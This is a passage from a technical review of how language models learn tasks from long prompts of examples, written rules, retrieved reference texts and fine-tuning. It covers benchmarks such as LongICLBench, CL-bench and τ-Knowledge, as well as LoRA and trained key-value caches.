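Li and colleagues built LongICLBench to find out whether models could learn tasks with many labels from long prompts. They tested 15 models on six datasets with 28 to 174 labels. Each prompt had between one and five rounds of demonstrations, and a round contained one example of every label. The hardest dataset, Discovery, gives the model two sentences and asks which of 174 connecting words or phrases belongs between them. Here are the percentages of correct answers for the four commercial models, with Banking-77 for comparison:

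| Model | Banking-77, 1 round | Banking-77, 5 rounds | Discovery, 1 round | Discovery, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 71.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 | 70.4 | 14.0 | 2.8 |

Random guessing would get 0.6% on Discovery, so three of these models did no better than chance with five rounds of examples. A fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller and older network, gets 87%. Li and colleagues concluded that long prompts of examples were still too hard for the models of the time.

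Bertsch and colleagues replied that models that fail a task with long prompts also fail it with short ones. In their own runs, accuracy on Discovery was near zero at every length and dropped as demonstrations increased from 5 to 10. On TacRED, which asks how two people or organisations in a sentence are related, accuracy dropped as they increased from 1 to 10. If a model can't do a task with ten examples, its failure with a thousand is weak evidence that length is the problem.

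The reply is largely right about Discovery. The first round's 10,000 tokens fill less than a twelfth of GPT-4 Turbo's window, and the model had already failed by then. But the near-zero score with 10 demonstrations is weak evidence, because they show at most 10 of the 174 labels. The problem is more likely that several connecting words fit most pairs of sentences, and five examples of each word can't teach the model which one the dataset tends to use. A network like BERT can train on at least 10,000 Discovery examples per label.

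The reply doesn't explain the results on Banking-77, where short prompts work well. Claude 3 Opus got 62.6% right with two rounds but 26.0% with five, even though the five-round prompt was only 14,000 tokens long. But GPT-4 Turbo improved with more rounds on both Banking-77 and TacRED. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months after Opus, showed no such drop when Bertsch and colleagues gave it up to 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. The drops therefore look like faults of particular models, and such faults tend to disappear.

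### Long prompts in the leading models of late 2026

Many of these limits have disappeared. As recently as 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input got longer, even on tasks as simple as repeating words. The best evidence of improvement since then comes from OpenAI's eight-needle test, which measures interference between similar items. The model is given a very long conversation containing eight almost identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and has to reproduce the answer to one of them, say the sixth.

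In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* reported that, near one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. By September, according to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and one million. At least one leading model can now find an item almost anywhere in a full window, even among close copies.

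Connecting many items is still harder than finding one. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of links between points in a network. One version asks which points link directly to a given point, and another asks which points can be reached by following links outwards for several steps. The guide site Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. With a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 on direct links but 79.4 on following links outwards. With 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the outward task.

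Models have even more room for improvement on work with real documents. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether they can combine information scattered across long medical records, as insurance staff do. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 41.7%. Some of the difficulty must come from the medicine and the paperwork, but the test can't separate this from the effect of length because it doesn't compare long records with short ones.

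None of these tests requires a model to learn a task from demonstrations. They show that a leading model can read a million tokens of examples, but whether those examples improve its performance depends on the task.

### Which kinds of task gain

Zou and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open models, with 3.8 to 123 billion weights, on 21 tasks from 12 datasets. Classification improved steadily with more demonstrations, as expected when each new example may show a new label. Summarisation also improved, but by less and less. Performance hardly improved on translation and multiple-choice science questions. Scores on symbolic puzzles rose for some models and fell for others. Maths improved only when strong models were given demonstrations with worked solutions.

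To explain the pattern, Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks using the removal test from the previous section. They labeled five tasks "similar-sample learning" because the models relied on the most similar demonstrations. Four of these were classification tasks, and the fifth, naming a shape from the code that draws it, is effectively classification too. They labeled the other 11 tasks "all-sample learning". They hypothesized that these tasks require the model to take in the whole prompt.

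Further tests support the first category. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with only the tenth of the demonstrations most similar to the message as with all of them, particularly in long prompts. Most demonstrations in a long prompt therefore add little for any single message, and the long prompt helps only because different demonstrations are useful for different messages.

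The second category is more doubtful. Zou and colleagues also compared new demonstrations with repeated copies of the same ones, and on some of the 11 tasks the new ones were hardly better. A model that learned from the whole prompt should have gained from the new ones. On those tasks, the model seems to need a few examples to see what kind of answer to give, and the rest of its performance depends on abilities it already has or lacks.

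### Demonstrations with written-out reasoning

A worked solution seems to offer more to learn than a label because it shows a method, but it also takes more space. Chung and colleagues found that a geometry problem with its solution can be about 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example, and they tested at most 128 demonstrations.

Models that answer without long reasoning often got worse on maths as the number of worked examples grew. That included Llama 3.3 70B, so small size wasn't the reason. Models trained to reason at length before they answer did better. Chung and colleagues say that these models improve consistently, which is true of QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 on maths. Their figures for two other reasoning models are less tidy:

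| Task and model | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3 14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory, Qwen3 14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Detective stories, Qwen3 14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Detective stories, GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

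GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on geometry from eight times as many examples. Qwen3 14B gained seven points, all from the last increase in the number of examples, and used 24% fewer reasoning tokens with 128 examples than with 16. Turning off its reasoning lowered its score with 128 examples from 73.1% to 65.8%.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the models learned methods from the solutions. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first demonstration, which was wrong for every other problem. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3 14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. They take this as direct evidence that models absorb procedures from the prompt, but it is only some evidence, because the drops amount to 6 and 12 of the 479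 test problems. With the replaced solutions, the smaller model still made nearly seven-eighths of its gain from 16 to 128 demonstrations, so most of that gain did not depend on the methods shown. The larger model made about half of its gain.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Several models did better with example solutions they had generated themselves than with solutions from the dataset or a stronger model, even when the self-generated ones ended in wrong answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model understands its own style of reasoning most easily.

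The order of worked solutions matters more as their number grows, the reverse of what happens in classification. Chung and colleagues therefore looked for a good order. They treated each demonstration's embedding as a point in space, so that an ordering becomes a path through the points. At each point they measured the angle by which the path turns:

*θ*ᵢ = arccos [ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ₊₁) / (|*v*ᵢ| |*v*ᵢ₊₁|) ]

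where *v*ᵢ is the step from demonstration *i* − 1 to demonstration *i*. Paths with smaller turns tended to give higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.55 between total turning and accuracy on maths). Trying every order is impossible, so they wrote a program that finds a short path with few sharp turns in under a minute.

On geometry, the smoother order raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0% to 81.2% with 16 demonstrations and from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64, but only from 75.8% to 76.0% with 128. GPT-5.2 scored about five points higher with 16 well-ordered demonstrations than with 128 in either order. On number theory, the smoother order helped only a little and sometimes hurt. As a control, the researchers also tested an order that kept similar demonstrations close together but made the path turn sharply. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 72.7% with this order and 80.4% with the smooth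 one, so grouping similar problems can't explain the whole benefit.

### Translation into and out of rarer languages

Translation seems ideal for a long prompt because a language has thousands of words and forms that a model may not know, and every example can show some of them. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with little good training data.

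They used two models with windows of a million tokens, Qwen2.5 7B and Nemotron 8B, and doubled the examples step by step from 128 tokens to about a million. The examples were ordinary web text in the language, instructions with answers in the language, or sentences paired with their English or Indonesian translations. The score, chrF++, measures how much the output overlaps with a human translation, from 0 to 1. These are the results with English sentence pairs:

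| Direction and model | No examples | Best score | Tokens of examples at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese to English, Qwen | 0.400 | 0.439 | 262,000 |
| Javanese to English, Nemotron | 0.487 | 0.517 | 8,000 |
| English to Javanese, Qwen | 0.298 | 0.325 | 65,000 |
| English to Javanese, Nemotron | 0.358 | 0.399 | 32,000 |

Scores improved by only about 0.04 in total, mostly within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Choosing the better model mattered more, since Nemotron with no examples translated Javanese into English better than Qwen did with any prompt. Scores dropped once the examples filled more than about half of the window, and Qwen's sometimes fell to their starting level or below. Qwen's answers also suddenly became much longer, a sign that it was no longer processing the prompt normally. Salim and colleagues suggest that attention was spread too thinly over the examples.

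Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the gains had mostly stopped long before the scores fell. Instructions and answers written only in Javanese, with no translations, raised Nemotron's Javanese-to-English score to 0.517, the same score it reached with sentence pairs. The examples seem mainly to have primed the model for the language, much as demonstrations with random labels can still help a model recognise a task. They are less likely to teach it the right translation of a rare word, since a random sentence probably doesn't contain the rare word in the next input.

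The study is a hard test of many-shot prompting in that its examples came from a different source than the test sentences. Earlier studies with better results usually took both from the same collection. Both models are also small, and Salim and colleagues think larger ones might make better use of the examples. Some researchers have tried putting grammar books in the prompt.

### Tables of data and training for many examples

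A table of data with unnamed columns gives a model almost nothing to recognise. Each row might hold a patient's measurements and a diagnosis, but the prompt shows only numbers and a label, and the model has to work out how they are connected. Extra rows ought to help, as they do for ordinary statistical methods. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, compared several models on 32 datasets of this kind, and these are the average accuracies:

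| Method | 8 examples | 64 | 512 | Gain from 8 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 57.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with the new training | 58.4 | 70.0 | 75.3 | 16.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.3 | 65.9 | 71.1 | 15.8 |
| Random forest | 59.1 | 71.4 | 77.7 | 18.6 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the eight rows closest to the new one and takes a weighted vote, with closer rows counting more. With 512 examples, it beat GPT-5 mini by almost nine points. The commercial models had all the rows in their prompts and could have improved just by looking up similar ones, but they failed to use that information.

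Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B to learn from long lists of examples. The training worked like this:

1. A program invents a small network of variables, in which each variable depends on others through a random formula with some noise. One variable becomes the label, with 2 to 10 possible values.
2. The program generates up to 1,024 labelled rows from this network and 50 rows without labels. Each row has between 5 and 50 columns.
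3. It converts every number to a whole number from 0 to 999, which saves tokens and lets more rows fit.
4. The model reads the labelled rows and predicts the labels of the other 50, and training adjusts its weights towards the correct answers.
5. The program repeats this with about 3 million different networks.

At first the model often learned nothing, because many random tasks are too hard or too noisy. For the first million tasks, the researchers therefore kept only the test rows that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had labelled correctly. The whole process used LoRA and took 300 hours on 40 graphics processors.

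The training taught the model how to use examples. It can't have taught the model the answers to the test datasets, because the invented tasks contain no facts about patients or banks. Accuracy kept rising up to 1,024 examples and prompts of 131,000 tokens, although the training prompts were no longer than 32,000 tokens. The model also kept its general knowledge, scoring 75.4% on the MMLU exam questions.

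This is good evidence that the early plateau isn't inherent to in-context learning. A model with 7 billion weights could learn from hundreds of rows once it had the right training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two commercial models. Both were among their makers' smaller models, and the researchers removed column names that the models could have used. The result also doesn't show whether practice on invented tables would help with geometry or Javanese.

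The trained model still fell further behind the random forest as the number of examples grew, from 0.7 points with 8 examples to 2.4 points with 512. This widening gap is consistent with the falling efficiency that Joo and Klabjan measured on their artificial curves. TabICL, a network designed only for tables, reached 80.9% with 512 examples.

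## Giving rules and reference texts instead of examples

A developer can sometimes write down what a set of demonstrations should teach. One sentence can explain that the bank files stolen wallets under lost cards, and a prompt that includes it doesn't need a dozen labelled messages about theft. Other written knowledge is longer, such as manuals, grammar books and company policies, and some collections of these don't fit in a context window of a million tokens.

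### One rule or many cases

The verbs in COGS show how much space a rule can save. A prompt has to convey whether each of 62 verbs has an agent or a theme as its subject, and it could do this in any of these forms (the token counts are estimates):

| Form | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | a sentence and its logical form for each of the 62 verbs, at 15 tokens each | 930 |
| List | "The subject is the theme with these verbs and the agent with all others", then the 21 theme verbs | 60 |
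| Rule | "The subject is the theme if the event happens to it, and the agent if it acts." | 20 |

The list and the rule each need a demonstration or two to show the notation, which adds about 30 tokens. The rule also covers verbs that nobody thought to list, but it gets some of COGS wrong. It would make the goose in "The goose baked" the theme, since geese don't normally bake, whereas COGS makes it the agent. The developer can add such cases as exceptions. If the rule takes *R* tokens and each of *E* exceptions takes *e*, the total is

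*R* + *e* · *E*

Ten exceptions at 2 tokens each bring the total to 40 tokens, which is still shorter than the list. If most verbs were exceptions, the rule would be useless and the prompt would be a list again.

A rule can't shorten facts that follow no pattern. Suppose the makers of COGS had tossed a coin for each verb. There would be 2⁶² possible results but only 2ᵇ different texts of *b* bits, so most of the results would have no description much shorter than 62 bits, however cleverly someone worded it. In general, *N* unrelated facts with *v* equally likely values each need about

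*N* · log₂ *v*

bits. A bank that sends complaints about 500 products to 16 desks, for reasons long forgotten, has to give the model the whole table. At 6 tokens for a line like "Juniper: T4", that takes 3,000 tokens. Demonstrations of 27 tokens each would take 13,500. The table is shorter because it leaves out the customers' wording, but it still grows with every new product.

Other knowledge follows a pattern that nobody can put into words. For example, a bank's staff may agree on which complaints are urgent without being able to say why. The developer then has only labelled examples to work from.

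### A grammar book as a prompt

A language combines rules that apply to thousands of sentences with words that are mostly arbitrary. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could learn Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia by fewer than 200 people and almost absent from the web, from reference material alone. They gave the models material from a 500-page grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and tested them on 50 short sentences in each direction between Kalamang and English. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, a metric related to the chrF++ used for Javanese. The best model reached 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same material reached 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

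The book contains more than 1,000 translated example sentences as well as written rules, so the model may not have learned the language from the rules alone. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the rules and the example sentences separately. It also points out that in Google's evaluation, the person who rated the model's translations also rated their own.

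Aycock and colleagues combined the test sentences into one set of 100 and used chrF++, which also takes word order into account. These are the scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with prompt lengths in words and punctuation marks:

| Added to the prompt | Length | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
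| The book's translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five of the book's sentences for each word of the input | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations added nothing to the translated sentences when the model translated into English. They added 3.6 points when it translated into Kalamang, but most of this gap closed when the researchers neatly formatted the sentences with their glosses, which are notes on the meaning and grammar of each word. The glossed sentences alone scored 33.7. Choosing sentences separately for each input worked even better for translation into Kalamang and used less than a hundredth of the book's text.

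Vocabulary probably explains much of this. In one of the book's sentences, "sor" means fish, and the ending "at" marks it as the object of the verb. One rule covers that ending for many nouns, but no rule gives the word for fish. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test vocabulary in a prompt predicted the prompt's score well, and that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the words they contained.

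They conclude, a little too strongly, that there is no evidence that language models can use grammatical explanations for translation. When they added a word list and 400 more sentences to both kinds of prompt, the version with explanations still scored 3 points higher when translating into Kalamang (43.7 against 40.7), though not into English. The model also had to put its translation on the first line of its answer, so it could not work through the grammar first. A person with a grammar book would also do badly under that condition. Models that reason at length before they answer may get more from the explanations.

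Providing the whole book made translation worse for Guarani, a South American language that the model already knew a little. The score was 26.6 with no added material, 25.8 with the book's translations and 22.2 with the whole book. Written grammar helped more when the task was about grammar itself. In one test, the model had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with its words in the wrong order. Adding a standardised description of the language's features, such as its word order, to the book's translations raised accuracy by up to 3 points.

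For teaching a procedure, a written description can work far better than an example. *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that can use software tools, on looking up economic figures on official websites. GPT-5 mini attempted 100 tasks three times each. Without help, it succeeded in 41.0% of runs. When given the full record of a successful run on a closely related task, it succeeded in only 7.0%, and it often failed because it stopped too early. GPT-5 then rewrote each record as a general procedure, with placeholders for the country and date and instructions for checking the result. When given the matching procedure, GPT-5 mini succeeded in 49.3% of runs. The records and procedures also differed in length and format, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from stating the steps in general terms.

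### Tasks built on invented knowledge

Dou, Zhang and colleagues released CL-bench, a larger test of written knowledge, in February 2026. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was very unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual of a fictional product or a set of experimental measurements. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these texts. Without the texts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. The average input has 10,400 tokens and the longest has 65,000, so every input fits easily in a current context window.

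Each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria, and a model solves it only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. The strict scoring makes the models look worse than they may be. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would meet all 17 in

0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24%

of tasks. Failures on the same task probably occur together, so GPT-5.1's true rate per criterion is likely to be lower than 92%. GPT-5.1 also did the grading. People who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with more than 90% of them, which is good but leaves some doubt about differences of a few points.

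One context is the documentation for a drone delivery system. The user wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and insists on skipping the safety checks with force_launch_override(), a function that does not exist. The model should refuse the override and write a safe sequence of commands using the documented functions. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

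Such partial use of a text was typical. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused something and 35% broke a formatting instruction (many did more than one). The stronger models ignored less of the text, but every model misused something in at least 60% of its failed answers.

Models did best where they could look up an explicit provision and apply it. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on invented laws and regulations. Legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and arguments, was much harder for the models. The detailed scores don't really support Dou and colleagues' conclusion that inferring a law from data is harder than applying a stated one, which they base on an average of only 11.8% in the category that requires such inference. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, compared with 23.7% of those with stated rule systems,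 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. The category's low average comes from its tasks with observational records and simulated environments.

By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had taken the lead with 27.9%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. This figure is probably out of date, since GPT-5.4 is several releases behind the leading models of late 2026. A related test, HANDBOOK.md, checks whether agents follow long company policies while they work. The best score in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is 52.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 47.1%. Applying a long set of unfamiliar rules correctly is evidently still hard, even when the whole text fits in the prompt.

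### Fetching reference text on demand

An agent doesn't need to have all of its reference material in the prompt. It can read files as it needs them, much as a clerk looks up a policy:

1. The developer saves each procedure or document as a file with a name and a short description.
2. The prompt lists the names and descriptions but leaves out the contents.
3. The model reads the request and asks for the file that seems relevant.
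4. The program that runs the model adds the file's text to the conversation.
5. The model acts on it or asks for another file.

Developers often call a file of instructions like this a skill. Some agents get a search tool or a command line instead of a list. In either case, the model can learn from one document that it needs another, which a single similarity search can't do. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 procedures with almost 3 million tokens, about three times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. The procedures' names and descriptions take up only about 14,000 tokens, or 0.48% of the library.

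Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, compared fetching with loading everything. They invented a bank with 698 documents about its products, policies and internal procedures, 195,000 tokens in all. In each of 97 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes the customer's accounts. It succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. Only the documents mention 51 of the software functions, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't use them. These are the percentages of tasks completed in a single attempt:

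| What the agent has | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in the prompt | about 12 | about 12 | not tested |
| Search by embedding (Qwen3) | 24.7 | 12.9 | 19.6 |
| Files it can search from a command line | 25.5 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| Only the documents the task requires | 32.7 | 33.3 | 39.7 |

The documents a task requires average about 5,200 tokens, less than 3% of the collection. A prompt containing the whole collection includes these documents, so the rest of the text lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by about 21 points each. Fetching documents recovered most of this loss for GPT-5.2 but very little for Gemini 3 Pro. Fetching also took a lot of time, and with the command line GPT-5.2 needed about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 for nearly the same success rate.

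Even with exactly the right documents, no model completed 40% of the tasks. Some policies affect each other. For example, the bank rejects every credit limit increase while a dispute is pending. When a customer asked to dispute a payment and then raise her limit, many agents did so in that order. Newer models do much better on this benchmark. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

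With shorter texts, loading everything may do no harm to a strong model. Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, compared ways of loading instructions of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens on five benchmarks, mostly with an endpoint reported as GPT-5.5, and detected no difference in quality. The differences were in cost. Fetching requires extra calls, and each call sends the rest of the prompt again. If section *i* has *s*ᵢ tokens and the agent needs it with probability *p*ᵢ, and if the agent makes *r* calls where one would have done, fetching saves roughly

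Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ) *s*ᵢ − (*r* − 1) · (the rest of the prompt)

tokens, before counting the description of the loading tool. On simulated science experiments, where the agent usually needed one of 16 procedures, fetching cut input by 62.5%, with cached tokens counted at a tenth. On a question-answering task with only 2,000 tokens of instructions, the agent opened about two sections per question, and fetching increased input by 48%.

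Small models can fail with far less text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, hid a random code in each procedure and asked for the code from the procedure that fitted a request. With 50 procedures in the prompt (about 15,000 tokens), Qwen3 14B gave the right code 13% of the time. When the prompt first listed only names and descriptions, it succeeded 72% of the time and used 82% fewer tokens. But with 20 procedures, Qwen3 8B did better when everything was loaded at the start (68%) than when it was given only names and descriptions first (38%).

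### When the agent doesn't know what to look for

An agent fetches a document only if it realises that it lacks information. In one of the invented bank's tasks, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at the bonuses for other accounts. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to assumptions like this and to inefficient searching. With one of the embedding searches, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off found 28%.

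Agents sometimes don't open the reference text they are given. The software company Vercel gave coding agents a skill with current documentation for Next.js, its tool for building websites. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agents never opened the skill in 56% of cases. Agents passed every test when a compressed index of the documentation was always in the prompt, but at most 79% with the skill, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*. Vercel was testing its own product, but the result has a plausible explanation. A model that remembers an old version of a function has no obvious reason to check whether it has changed.

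Text that is always in the prompt doesn't help if the agent could easily have found the information itself. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), coding agents with a written overview of a codebase didn't reach the relevant files in meaningfully fewer steps than agents without one. So permanent prompt space is probably best used for facts that contradict the model's default assumptions, and for pointers to documents it wouldn't otherwise look for.

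Short descriptions also become less useful as a library grows. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes collections of around 80,000 skills in which choosing by name and description no longer works well, because only the full text shows how similar skills differ. The system then has to search the full text and rank the results before the agent sees them.

A library may also contain no procedure that fits the task. When Quan and Liu tested their 50 procedures on all 360 tasks in the benchmark, the agent completed 28.1% with no procedures, 11.4% with all 50 in the prompt and 28.3% with the five whose names and purposes best matched the task. Retrieval helped on tasks that had a matching procedure, but on other tasks it supplied procedures that were only roughly similar, and these did enough harm to cancel the gain. Even with a suitable procedure, an agent can fail by misjudging how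 it applies. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills, often by following steps mechanically after conditions had changed.

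## Training the task's knowledge into the model's weights

A bank that puts its routing table, label descriptions or labelled messages in the prompt pays for that text on every call. If it fine-tunes the model instead, it pays to train on the material once, at the start, and afterwards the prompt needs only the customer's message.

### What changes and what it costs

In each training step, the program gives the model some inputs, measures how much probability it assigns to the correct outputs, and changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. If training goes well, the model sends complaints about the Juniper account to T4 even though its prompt doesn't mention T4. The training set can be far larger than any context window.

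The knowledge still has to come from data, usually a lot of it, as the comparisons by Bertsch and colleagues and by Milios and colleagues showed.

If training costs *F* and saves *s* on each call, it pays for itself after

*F* / *s*

calls. Retrieving 500 tokens of examples costs a tenth of a cent per message on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Suppose training costs $500 and the trained model has the same price per token. The bank, with 100,000 messages a day, recovers the money in five days. A firm with one message an hour needs 57 years.

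The developer has to retrain the model whenever the knowledge changes. If the bank moves Juniper complaints from T4 to T7, a prompt needs only one edited line, while a fine-tuned model needs new examples, another training run, and tests to check that nothing else got worse. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, list forgetting and the removal of outdated knowledge among the unsolved problems of frequent retraining. Although their paper argues for training, they recommend keeping temporary and fast-changing information in a searchable store.

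### Low-rank adapters

LoRA makes training cheaper by leaving each large weight matrix *W* as it is and adding the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *B* · *A*

A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. A company can keep one copy of the model and a small adapter for each task, and it can switch off an adapter that performs badly.

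An adapter can still damage the model's other abilities. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters of different sizes to store a long text. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on unrelated exam questions from MMLU fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With their own method, which trains a cache instead of an adapter, accuracy fell only 0.4 points over a similar range of sizes.

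### Trained caches

Eyuboglu and colleagues replace a document's key-value cache with a much smaller one whose contents come from training:

1. Split the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Put a chunk in the model's prompt and have the model write questions about it and answer them.
3. Remove the chunk, put a small trainable cache in its place, and have the model predict the same conversations.
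4. Adjust the cache, but not the model, until these predictions match the ones the model makes with the chunk in its prompt.

Step 4 minimises the sum, over all tokens of the conversations, of

KL( *p*(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ *p*(next token | cache, conversation so far) )

where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The invented questions are essential. When the researchers trained a cache to predict the document's own text, the model could recite the document almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of questions about it.

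On average, the trained caches matched the quality of having the full text in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory. The method also works on texts that don't fit in the window. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache on a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang grammar book for a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. The cache scored 11 chrF points higher than a prompt with about the first 130,000 tokens of the book and matched a prompt with a 60,000-token version shortened by hand. Training a cache of this quality took about 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors.

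A single cache for a whole collection needs retraining whenever one document changes. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, therefore trained one cache per document, using Qwen3 8B. With the records of 20 fictional patients, these were the percentages of correct answers:

| Caches loaded | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right patient's | 73.6 | 79.0 |
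| All 20 | 26.0 | 77.8 |

The model got 37.5% right with no records, so loading 20 separately trained caches was worse than loading none. Eyuboglu and colleagues had combined separately trained caches successfully, but only two at a time. Joint training fixes the problem by sometimes loading other patients' caches alongside the right one, so that each cache is trained to work with others loaded.

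How far a document can shrink depends on what is in it. On technical support notes, accuracy was 74.7% with either the full text or a cache a hundredth of its length. On financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the full text to 62.7% with a cache half as long and 23.0% with one a hundredth as long. Unrelated facts have no short description, either in a cache or in words, so the bank's table of products and desks would probably compress badly too.

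Trained caches can also interfere with unrelated requests. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested general knowledge, instruction following and whether the model wrongly brought the document into its answers. The caches interfered more than the full document did, although the original study had found only a small drop on MMLU. Including a small share of general questions in the training data greatly reduced the interference, as did a simple classifier that removes the cache when a question is unrelated to the document.

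### Updating weights while reading

A model can also change its weights as it reads a prompt. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to the latest 8,000 tokens and store older text in the weights. The model predicts each token of the prompt before reading it. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of its weights by

*W*ₙₑ𝓌 = *W* − *η* · (average gradient of the prediction error)

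where *η* sets the size of the step. It changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these has an unchanging partner layer that protects what the model already knew. An earlier training phase chooses starting weights that will work well after such updates.

With 3 billion weights, the model matched full attention at predicting text up to 128,000 tokens long and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. Prediction accuracy is averaged over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence that the model can recall one private label after compression. Exact recall is improving, at least in small models. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.3 billion weights found a hidden passkey with over 90% accuracy in texts eight times as long as those in training.

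Both methods need a model trained for the purpose. Doing the same with an ordinary model takes a lot of computation. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), updating all the weights once on a 100,000-token prompt takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens.

### A bound for stored combinations

Suppose a bank has 50 accounts, which form 1,225 pairs, and the fee for moving money between any two accounts follows a rule the model has never seen. One system stores past transfers with their fees and retrieves similar ones for each question, while another trains on the same transfers. Xu, Dai and Zhang prove a theorem about how many examples each system needs.

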